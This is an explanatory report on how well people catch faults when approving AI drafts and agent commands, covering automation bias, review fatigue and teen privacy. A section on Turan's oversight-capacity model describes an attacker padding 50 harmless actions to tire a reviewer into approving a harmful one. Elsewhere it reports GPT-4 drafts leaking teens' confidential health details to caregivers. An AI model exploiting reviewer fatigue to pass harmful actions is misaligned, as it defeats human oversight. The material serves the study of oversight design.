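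Errors were probably still rare. If the tutors caught one in three, there were 15, or 0.4% of the drafts. If they caught one in ten, there were 50, or 1.4%. Errors were also unusually easy for LearnLM to avoid, because the platform supplied the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. A model answering a child's questions about a grandfather's illness would not be given the equivalent information.

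Supervised chats lasted 5.1 minutes on average, compared with 3.9 for a tutor alone. But in a small simulation after the trial, with other tutors playing the pupils, each tutor managed 3.5 chats at once when supervising, compared with 2.3 alone. The LearnLM Team and Eedi estimate that this would raise chats per hour from 35 to 41. The gain comes from dividing the tutor's attention among more pupils, and the simulation did not measure whether tutors then missed more faults.

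### Doctors reviewing faulty drafts

To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know which drafts are faulty. Biro and colleagues arranged this in a simulation that they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they asked 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

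- a misspelt medication name;
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. On average, they missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

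Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least four others must have changed something in each draft and left the error in place. The filter formula assumed that approvers who miss a fault leave the draft alone, but these doctors often didn't. An edit is therefore not proof that the approver checked the draft.

Four of the 18 drafts were faulty and the doctors caught about a third of them, so roughly 15% of the replies would have reached patients with a serious error. This is not an estimate for real clinics, because the researchers chose the mix of drafts. The detection rate is more worrying because it would be low even if errors were rare, and perhaps lower still, since Biro and colleagues suspect that seeing mostly sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant. All the doctors worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many would have made the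 same mistakes writing the replies themselves.

The blood clot and the ketoacidosis were errors of omission. The drafts may have read well, and the evidence against them was in the patients' messages. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the reply about the sick child. To catch an omission, a doctor has to read the message and decide what the reply should contain, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

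AI drafts may be especially likely to omit questions. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto et al., 2026) compared clinicians' replies to patients with drafts from language models. About 36% of the clinicians' replies asked about symptoms and 30% asked about medication. For three small models without special training or prompting, the figures were 2% and 5%. These models offered an assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. When a 32-year-old woman on medication for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous, her doctor asked whether she might be pregnant, while the AI draft suggested adjusting her diet.

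### Automation bias

Some of the doctors' misses may be due to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation.

In the clearest experiment Sánchez found, Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a grade for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists graded this share of the mammograms correctly:

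| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably exaggerate the harm in practice. No patient depended on the answers, and Sánchez notes that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The table also compares wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving accuracy.

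*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids that last problem, because its nine readers assessed brain scans both with and without AI. It looked at cases where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with the false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers did not change. Each group made only 30 such assessments, but as in the mammography experiment, the least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead.

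What a machine leaves out can also mislead people. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. They seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing was there. A parent whose app screens stories for frightening content may likewise assume that a story without a warning has none.

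Approvers can judge a case correctly and still act on the AI's error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors graded breast scans and recommended next steps with an AI risk estimate beside them. When the estimate was wrong but the trainees graded the scan correctly, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases.

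Training may not do much to protect approvers from wrong AI advice. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Those given advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given advice without them. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. If that holds more widely, labelling a draft as AI-written will not make approvers much more sceptical.

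### How drafts shape what approvers write

A draft can influence an approver even when it contains no error. In Chen and colleagues' study of cancer doctors, which Hu and colleagues reviewed, replies written with AI drafts were longer and more alike than those the doctors wrote alone. In a live trial led by Tai-Seale, doctors who could see drafts also wrote longer replies. Examples from that trial show doctors rewriting the substance but keeping the pleasantries.

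Generic phrasing hardly matters to a patient asking about a test result, but it could matter a great deal to someone who speaks through a device. If his therapist edits drafts instead of asking him what he would say, his phrases may all be correct and still sound like everyone else's. Neither of them could easily identify a particular phrase as the problem.

Approvers can also make good output worse. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper from radiologists' professional societies, describes *algorithmic aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, in which people reject information because it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors were consulting the model rather than approving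 its drafts, and the trial did not establish why they gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions. A reviewer who often makes needless edits can do more harm than good when the drafts are already excellent.

People and AI sometimes work well together. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the usual two-reader system, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is quick and easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits what parents face, since a mother can count the ducks in a picture much faster than she can verify an explanation of chemotherapy.

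### Whether editing saves any work

An approver who finds a fault still has to fix it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. The study behind this claim, by Seegmiller and colleagues, used a language model to estimate how much a clinician would have to delete from or add to each AI draft to arrive at the reply a clinician had written. The claim is plausible, but the study did not measure how long editing or writing took.

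They estimated that the best drafts would reduce editing by 25–26% compared with writing from scratch, and that another clinician's reply, used as a draft, would reduce it by 24%. So a draft that needs heavy editing is not necessarily bad, because clinicians write differently and an experienced colleague's reply would need about as much. Two sisters who take turns approving messages for their father would probably differ too, and each might rewrite sentences the other would have approved.

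Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that drafts will help substantially only once doctors change less than 30% of the text.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports small differences in how long 100 doctors at a Dutch hospital took to send 919 replies. The median time from last opening the patient's message to sending the reply was 157 seconds when doctors began with a blank page, 153 seconds when they kept at least a tenth of the AI draft, and 171 seconds when they began with the draft but discarded nearly all of it. Editing a poor draft may therefore take slightly longer than writing from scratch, although the researchers considered the total times similar. Doctors chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each group may have differed.

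A larger American study, covering more than 55,000 messages, found that replies took about 7% less time when clinicians used a draft. But TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that reading both the draft and the patient's message takes an estimated 135% longer than reading the message alone. Clinicians who read a draft and then decide against it lose that extra reading time. Clinicians may still find drafts worthwhile. In a pilot led by Garcia, which Hu and colleagues reviewed, they saved no measurable time but reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion.

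In ordinary practice, clinicians ignore most of the drafts. Hu and colleagues report that clinicians used between 12% and 20% of them in several live pilots, and in one of these pilots used only 2.6% with little or no editing. This looks much safer than the simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which many doctors sent faulty drafts unedited. Doctors can ignore a poor draft because they know how to write the reply themselves. A father who can't explain photosynthesis can only approve the tutor's explanation or block it and leave his daughter without an explanation, and he has little basis for choosing.

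### What this means for parents and caregivers

The tutors and doctors in these studies checked work in their own fields. Parents and family caregivers usually know the recipient far better than a professional would but know much less about the subject, so they will probably catch different faults.

Parents and caregivers should be best at catching drafts that are wrong for the particular person receiving them. Nearly two-thirds of the tutors' edits concerned pacing or tone, and a parent who has sat through years of homework with a child may judge both at least as well as a tutor who meets the pupil in a chat window. A caregiver also knows facts that the model may lack. A daughter will notice if the assistant tells her father to take a tablet that his doctor stopped last week, or suggests ringing a brother who has died. Relatives often underestimate what matters to the person they care for,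 but they can still check the draft against what they know about that person.

An approver has much less to go on when a draft is wrong about the subject matter. Suppose a mother asks an assistant about her son's vomiting, and it drafts a calm message for him about stomach bugs. Fifteen of 20 doctors failed to flag a similar reply, even though they had been trained to recognise the alternative diagnosis. Unlike the doctors, the mother can see how ill he looks, and that might alarm her enough to call someone. But the imaging studies suggest that people with less expertise are easier to sway, and even the least experienced readers in those studies had medical training. She might also sense that something is wrong and defer to the assistant anyway, as the trainees did when they graded a scan correctly and then followed the AI's incorrect advice.

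A single detection rate would hide this difference. Suppose an assistant drafts 100 messages for a man with dementia, and ten are faulty. Eight are wrong for him, perhaps because they are too brisk or mention his late wife as if she were alive, and two give unsafe advice about his medicines. His daughter catches seven of the eight but misses both messages with unsafe advice, so he receives them. Her overall detection rate is still 70%, about twice that of the doctors in the simulation.

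The company should therefore measure how often approvers catch each kind of fault, and it should not count a relative's approval as a check on medical facts. Someone who knows the subject has to check those facts before the relative sees them. A pharmacist could approve the wording of the medication reminders, and the daughter could then decide when her father hears them and in what tone.

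## How review fatigue sets in

*Review fatigue* is the decline in an approver's scrutiny as the number of outputs to check grows. The doctors who missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts had only 18 messages to review, but a daughter who checks what an assistant tells her father has new messages to review every day, perhaps for years. If review fatigue affects her, she may catch seven of every eight ill-judged messages in the first week but only three or four of every eight a few months later.

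### A thousand people approving commands

The most detailed figures on this decline come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve commands before running them. This was per-output approval, but the approver was also the recipient.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who did coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they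 had answered 50 or more prompts.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results a week before it began replacing human approval with that check by default, so it had an interest in human approval looking poor. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so developers working on their own machines may well catch more than 13.6%.

Still, fatigue explains only part of the result. If the testers had kept to the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and nearly 900 would still have got through. Some of the early misses may be due to automation bias, and some testers may not have read the prompts. Anthropic also doesn't report how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it, part of the drop reflects differences between testers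 rather than fatigue.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are for harmless, routine commands. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole job, users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of single requests. People evidently push back when they think their answer matters. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans, though, since a developer can reject a safe plan because she would rather do the job another way.

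Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. These users were approving outputs in advance instead of one at a time, probably to stop the interruptions rather than because they had worked out which commands were safe.

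### Loss of vigilance

At least four things could cause a decline like the one among the testers, and they don't all apply equally to families. The one studied longest is the loss of vigilance over time. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for occasional brief signals, such as a pointer on a clock-like dial making a double step. They detected fewer as time went on, and his later work showed a decline after the first half hour for sounds as well as sights. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since Mackworth's.

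Psychologists still disagree about what changes when people monitor something for a long time. People may become worse at telling a signal from everything else, or they may detect it as well as before but become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Klein and Feltmate emphasize a third possibility, that people stop paying attention for stretches because they look away or daydream. These are different problems for a product designer. A mother may notice an odd sentence in a story but no longer think it worth stopping for, in which case she needs a reason to act. If she is thinking about tomorrow's packed lunches, she doesn't notice the sentence at all.

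Mackworth's observers could not pause the dial, but a parent who reads ten questions before bedtime sets her own pace and finishes in a few minutes, so this cause of fatigue is probably minor for her. It matters more in shared use, for instance if a caregiver listens to an assistant talk with her husband for an hour in case the assistant says something wrong.

### Habituation to repeated prompts

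People also respond less to something they have seen before, even when they are not tired. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports that brain responses to such warnings also weaken with repetition.

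Evidence from clinics suggests that repeated prompts do the most harm when they are useless. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to more than 1.2 million automatic reminders, such as that a patient was due a vaccine. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to act on any given reminder. That likelihood was a further 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

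But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to respond, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. An earlier study of a different alert, which invited doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, did find that responses fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues compare repeated reminders to false alarms, from which people learn that an alarm is unreliable. Their data cannot prove this explanation, because clinicians who get many repeats may differ in other ways. If it is right, a daughter who is asked to approve "Good morning, Dad" every day will learn that approval requests don't matter, and she may treat the message about his heart tablets the same way.

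### The rarity of errors

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. When the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have found the same effect even in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and that it is hard to reduce.

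People miss more targets when targets are rare, and the usual explanation is that they learn to expect nothing and become quicker to answer that nothing is there. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wandering attention could also explain the misses. Sixty people searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T in half the displays for some people and a tenth for others. On average, after one display in four, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The experiment relied on people's own reports of their thoughts, so it doesn't settle which way the causation runs. But it suggests that rare targets are missed partly because a search that almost never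 finds anything is boring, which makes it hard to stay vigilant.

A reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of the faults after a company improves its model. Suppose the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment applied to a parent reviewing 1,000 stories. If the old model produced 500 faulty stories, she would miss 7%, or 35. If the new model produced ten, she would miss 30%, or three. The child is far better off with the new model, but a company that measured the parent's detection rate on the old model would overestimate how much protection she adds to the new one.

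### Lack of time or energy

The popular theory of *decision fatigue* is that making decisions uses up mental energy, so later decisions get worse. Its best-known evidence is a study of judges who granted parole much more often in the morning or after a food break. Critics argued that the study probably overestimated the effect.

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested the theory of decision fatigue on nurses who answer a Swedish medical advice line and rate how urgently each caller needs care. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which few earlier studies had done. They compared nurses who had been working for hours with nurses who had just started, using the overlap between morning and afternoon shifts, and compared calls before and after breaks. Tired nurses did not fall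 back on their own most common rating or play safe with higher ones, as the theory predicts. In every main test, the data favoured no difference over the predicted effect by a factor of more than 22.

Choudhury and Saravanan (2026) point out in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* that experiments have also repeatedly failed to reproduce *ego depletion*, the related idea that self-control draws on a limited store. Only one of the 23 studies they reviewed concerned families. It surveyed 140 parents during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that stress had more effect on how they handled their children's food and exercise when they reported decision fatigue. A survey like this can't separate the effects of fatigue from those of other problems in the household.

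A parent may start reviewing stories after a day's work, with dinner still to make, and decide that checking even the first one isn't worth the trouble. This is a more common problem than fatigue from the reviewing itself. There is little reason to think that approving twenty stories leaves her unable to judge the twenty-first.

### Deciding to check less

People often know that they are choosing to check less. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much scrutiny. They checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, when the task didn't interest them or when the AI had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another called it a problem of discipline, not awareness, but a third admitted that they might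 not notice the lapse when they were really busy. One person started checking again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Some of this is sensible, since a suggestion for a birthday card doesn't need ten minutes of checking. But people have to choose which outputs to examine closely before examining them, and they can choose badly. In a follow-up experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two, a fault that the tests did not reveal. Participants knew that code could pass the tests and still be wrong. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults.

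Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success seems to have been enough to restore their trust, but the second figure comes from just six people. Across all tasks, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%), so the pattern may not hold in a larger study.

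The finding about confidence rests on more data. Participants failed to fix 43 hidden faults, and for 34 of them they had rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but it was often the wrong kind. For example, one program ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. Similarly, an approver can open every page of a story and correct a comma without considering whether the story suits the child.

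Participants also improved with practice, which a simple account of fatigue would not predict. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first three tasks. The researchers then showed them how their solutions had done, and they fixed 18 of 35 in the tasks that followed. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the faults they came across. The improvement may come from the feedback or from familiarity with the tasks. A parent who is out of the room when the robot asks its questions usually doesn't get this kind of feedback on what they missed.

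### What carries over to families

A parent has some likely advantages over a hired tester. She cares about the child, and she can read a story more easily than most people can read a command. She also faces fewer prompts, perhaps a dozen before bed, while a developer may get hundreds in a day in the middle of other work. Anthropic measured the decline within single sessions, so we can't tell from its figures whether a parent who approves ten stories a night recovers by the next evening or grows more fatigued over the week.

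The developers' situation probably does carry over to parents. Both want to get on with something else but have to answer a stream of requests that are nearly always fine. Parents may also, like developers, take one large decision more seriously than many small ones. A father might think hard about which subjects the robot should cover this month but approve question 43 with little thought.

The closest study to the family case is the home study by Ho and colleagues, in which parents reviewed a language model's questions before a robot asked them. The researchers visited 20 families once each, for two and a half hours. Seventeen of the parents were mothers. Most families were well off and the parents highly educated, so the study is weak evidence about households with less time and money.

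Each parent first wrote down real family situations in which skill, energy and time were high or low, such as being well rested but having chores to do. The parent then thought aloud while reviewing the model's questions for two picture books, one set on maths and one on literacy. Next, the researchers asked how the parent would use the software in each situation. Finally, parent and child read both books with the robot. The parent acted out one of the situations, was given a different one halfway through each book, and changed the robot's role to match.

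The researchers observed careful review. Eleven of the 20 parents worried about repetition, and nine checked whether questions were clear and coherent. One mother doubted that her daughter would understand "front legs" and "back legs" in a picture that showed the animal from the front. Another pointed out that the drawing didn't make clear how many of the black-bodied bugs were flying. But a researcher was listening, and the team looked after the child if the parent wanted. Nobody planted faults, so the study didn't measure what share of them parents would catch.

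What happens on a bad evening comes only from the interviews. The table shows how many parents described each way of handling the questions, and some parents described more than one:

| What parents said they would do | Short of time or energy | Plenty of both |
|---|---|---|
| Review and edit in detail | none | 8 |
| Skim, with minor edits | 9 | 6 |
| Reuse material they had already reviewed | 3 | none |
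| Use new material without review | 6 | none |
| Not use the system | 2 | 3 |

Six parents would use new material unreviewed on a bad evening, and five of them were among the eight who would edit it in detail on a good evening. A company therefore can't sort parents into careful and careless reviewers and worry only about the careless ones. If it tests its review screen on rested parents with an hour to spare, it will learn only how well they review at their best.

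Parents also tend to skip review when they are least likely to be in the room. Many parents said that on evenings when they had energy but no time, they would let the robot run the whole activity, and five of them said they would do so without reading the questions first.

Parents were predicting what they would do on imagined evenings, and their answers were not always consistent. Two would rather not use the system than leave a child alone with it, but one of them, a mother, also said the robot could take over while she went for a walk. A single visit also could not show whether parents lose vigilance or get used to the prompts. It provides evidence about time and energy, and mostly about what parents expect of themselves.

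Parents rated their child's maths and literacy before and after the reading session, and the later ratings were higher for the two most advanced levels of maths and for phonological awareness, the ability to hear the separate sounds in words. Ho and colleagues conclude that parents tended to underestimate their children. The study did not test the children independently, so some parents may have given higher ratings because they enjoyed the session. If the conclusion is right, a parent who reviews in a hurry will delete questions that the child could have answered. Parents could see the mistake by watching the child answer, but a parent in a hurry often won't be there to watch.

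### When more review lets more through

If scrutiny falls as the pile grows, sending an approver more to check can make the recipient less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a model of a coding agent. Software gives each proposed action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability on the nth item is

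r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the number of items the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 items, 60% at the 45th item, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. With C at 25, sending everything to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. With C at 50, sending everything let 39% through, compared with 22% at the best setting. Sending too few actions is also dangerous, because the software then passes harmful ones on its own, so the best setting is in between.

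Turan says that this is a simulation, not a study of people. The result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. The formula also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning. It doesn't include breaks that would let the reviewer recover.

In the model, an attacker can exploit review fatigue to get a harmful action approved. In one simulation, the attacker submits 50 harmless actions before the harmful one. If the software sends most routine actions for review, the tired reviewer approves the harmful one 40% of the time. If it sends only about a quarter of them, the attack fails until the attacker submits roughly 100 harmless actions first.

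A smaller, invented example shows what the trade-off depends on. An assistant drafts 100 messages a month for a man with dementia. Ten are risky because they concern his medicines or money, and 20% of those are faulty. The other 90 are routine, and 1% of those are faulty. If his daughter reviews all 100, she tires and catches 20% of the faults, but if she reviews only the risky ten, she catches 70% of the faults in them.

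| | Risky 10 | Routine 90 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected faults | 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Caught if she reviews everything | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Caught if she reviews only the risky ten | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

By reading a tenth of the messages, she catches more than twice as many faults. On average, 1.5 reach her father instead of 2.32.

The advantage depends on how steeply her attention falls. Reviewing only the risky ten is better only if her detection rate on them is more than 2.9 / 2 = 1.45 times her rate on the full hundred. In the example, it is 3.5 times as high. Suppose instead that she performed like Anthropic's testers and caught 17% of faults in the first fifty messages and 5% in the next fifty. She would catch about 0.32 faults by reading everything, at an average rate of 11%, and 0.34 by reading only the risky ten, at 17%. Reading only the ten would save her a lot of time but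 make her father hardly any safer, and most of the faults would reach him either way.

It also depends on who picks the ten. At a detection rate of 70%, the ten must contain at least 0.83 of the 2.9 expected faults to beat reviewing everything, and ten messages chosen at random would contain only 0.29. Risk is also hard to judge. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers, the cautious one called 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. For a family, the software would probably sort by topic, which works for a message about heart tablets. But a suggestion that he ring his dead brother would look routine if the software didn't know about the death.

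## What the approver should be told about the recipient

Approvers judge better when they know more about the recipient. A daughter who reviews the messages sent to her father, for example, can stop one about his dead brother only because she knows the brother is dead. A recipient's conversations with an assistant contain much of what an approver would want to know, but people confide less when they expect someone to be watching. A girl who thinks her mother will find out may never ask how the contraceptive pill works, so she doesn't get an answer and her mother still doesn't know she wanted one.

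Per-output approval makes this conflict hard to avoid, because an answer usually reveals the question. A father who checks the answer to "Why is Grandpa so thin?" learns that his daughter has noticed, which is probably good. If she had asked how people know whether they are gay, the draft would reveal something she may not be ready to tell him. Advance settings don't reveal her questions, and alerts reveal only what the company chooses to report.

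### The arguments for telling and for keeping quiet

When the approver is a parent, the argument for telling them is that parents are responsible for their children, cannot look after them well without knowing what is wrong, and are usually best placed to help. For example, in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft supports alerts about eating disorders because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents depends on parents helping to restore the child's weight.

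This argument's weakest assumption is that a parent who knows will do something that helps. Fitzsimmons-Craft notes that some parents contribute to the problem. Supervision may also achieve less than parents hope. According to Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction*, Meta's internal Project MYST, run with the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents and found little connection between parental supervision and compulsive use of social media. Teenagers who had been through stressful events were more likely to struggle to limit their use.

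That survey is only weak evidence against alerts. It covered overuse, not crises, and parents may supervise more closely because their child already has a problem, which would hide any benefit. It does count against assuming that giving parents more controls and information will automatically change what teenagers do.

The argument for confidentiality is that some people would rather go without help than have their family find out. *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access* (Arvisais-Anhalt, Lau et al., 2022) cites a survey in which 59% of girls under 18 said that if their parents were told they were seeking prescribed contraceptives, they would stop using some or all sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections. Untreated infections can damage fertility. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians*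 (Ip, Yang et al., 2021) describes a survey of 1,000 parents, most of whom favoured seeing adolescents' medical records even though they believed this would make adolescents withhold information from doctors.

The case for confidentiality with doctors may not apply to chatbots, because confidentiality with a doctor protects a conversation that usually leads to competent care. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that, after the teen version launched, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the institute's test messages warranted. A suicidal boy who stops confiding in ChatGPT is better off if he tells his aunt instead, but worse off if he tells nobody. I know of no study that shows which is more common.

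Few people accept either argument without exceptions. Doctors break confidentiality to save a life, and most parents don't want a transcript of every conversation. A sensible compromise would keep ordinary confidences private and report serious danger, but it would work only if the product can identify who is using it and detect danger.

### Who is using the account

Hospitals have tried to give parents and teenagers different access to the same medical record. Many US hospitals have a *patient portal*, a website where patients read their results and write to their doctors. A teenager gets an account, and a parent can register for a proxy account that shows less.

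Ip and colleagues examined 3,429 portal accounts belonging to patients aged 13 to 18 at three US children's hospitals. Each account had sent at least one message between 2014 and 2020. Software flagged an account if a message referred to the teenager in the third person, used a phrase such as "my daughter", or carried a guardian's name as its signature. At Rady Children's Hospital in San Diego, it flagged 53.3% of the accounts. Doctors then read the messages from 200 accounts at each hospital to see how often the software was right. At Rady, it had caught 81% of the accounts that guardians used and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. If p is the true share that guardians used, then

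0.81 × p + 0.03 × (1 − p) = 0.533,

which gives a p of about 0.64. The estimates for the other two hospitals were 70% and 76%.

These figures may be too low, because a guardian who reads without writing leaves no trace in the messages. They also cover only accounts that had sent a message, a little over a third of the total. Guardians' use fell as patients got older, but the software still flagged 40% to 50% of 17-year-olds' accounts.

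Few parents had the proxy account meant for them. These accounts were registered for 10% of the teenagers at one hospital, 7% at another and 0.3% at Rady. Some parents may have spied on their children or pressed them for the password, but Ip and colleagues also suggest more ordinary explanations, such as staff giving a parent the wrong login, families not knowing there were two kinds of account, and teenagers sharing the password willingly.

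In a smaller sample that doctors reviewed by hand, the odds that a teenager had raised a sensitive topic, such as birth control or drugs, were 95% lower at one hospital and 77% lower at another if a guardian used the account. Teenagers may hold back when a parent could be reading. But the accounts that guardians use also tend to belong to younger patients, who have fewer such questions, and a teenager whose guardian writes most of the messages has fewer chances to mention anything.

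A language model that drafts replies for these accounts has to identify who it is addressing. Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality* (2024) reports a test led by Gabriel Tse, a paediatrician at Stanford. GPT-4 drafted replies to 300 messages from the portals of patients aged 12 to 17. According to Hu and colleagues, it also had the patients' medications, test results and lists of health problems. Proxies had written 213 of the messages, and the text of another 52 didn't show who wrote them. GPT-4 identified 76% of the proxies' messages as such and missed about 50. Two of its replies gave a caregiver confidential information about the patient that the caregiver hadn't asked for.

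Two in 300 is less than 1%, but Tse points out that health systems handle thousands of messages a week. At 3,000 messages, the same rate would produce 20 breaches a week. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.4%. It would be higher among teenagers whose records contain something they want kept secret, since the other teenagers' records have no secrets to reveal. A clinician would normally read each draft before sending it, but doctors miss many faults in drafts, and a breach is easy to miss because the information is correct.

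Models do much better when they are explicitly asked who wrote a message. In *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*, Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether a parent or guardian had written each of 2,088 messages from teenagers' accounts. It identified about 98% of the guardians' messages, and did equally well when it also had to draft a reply. It wrongly attributed about 11% of the teenagers' own messages to a guardian. That error is less dangerous than missing a guardian, but it could lead a product to withhold an answer from the patient who asked for it.

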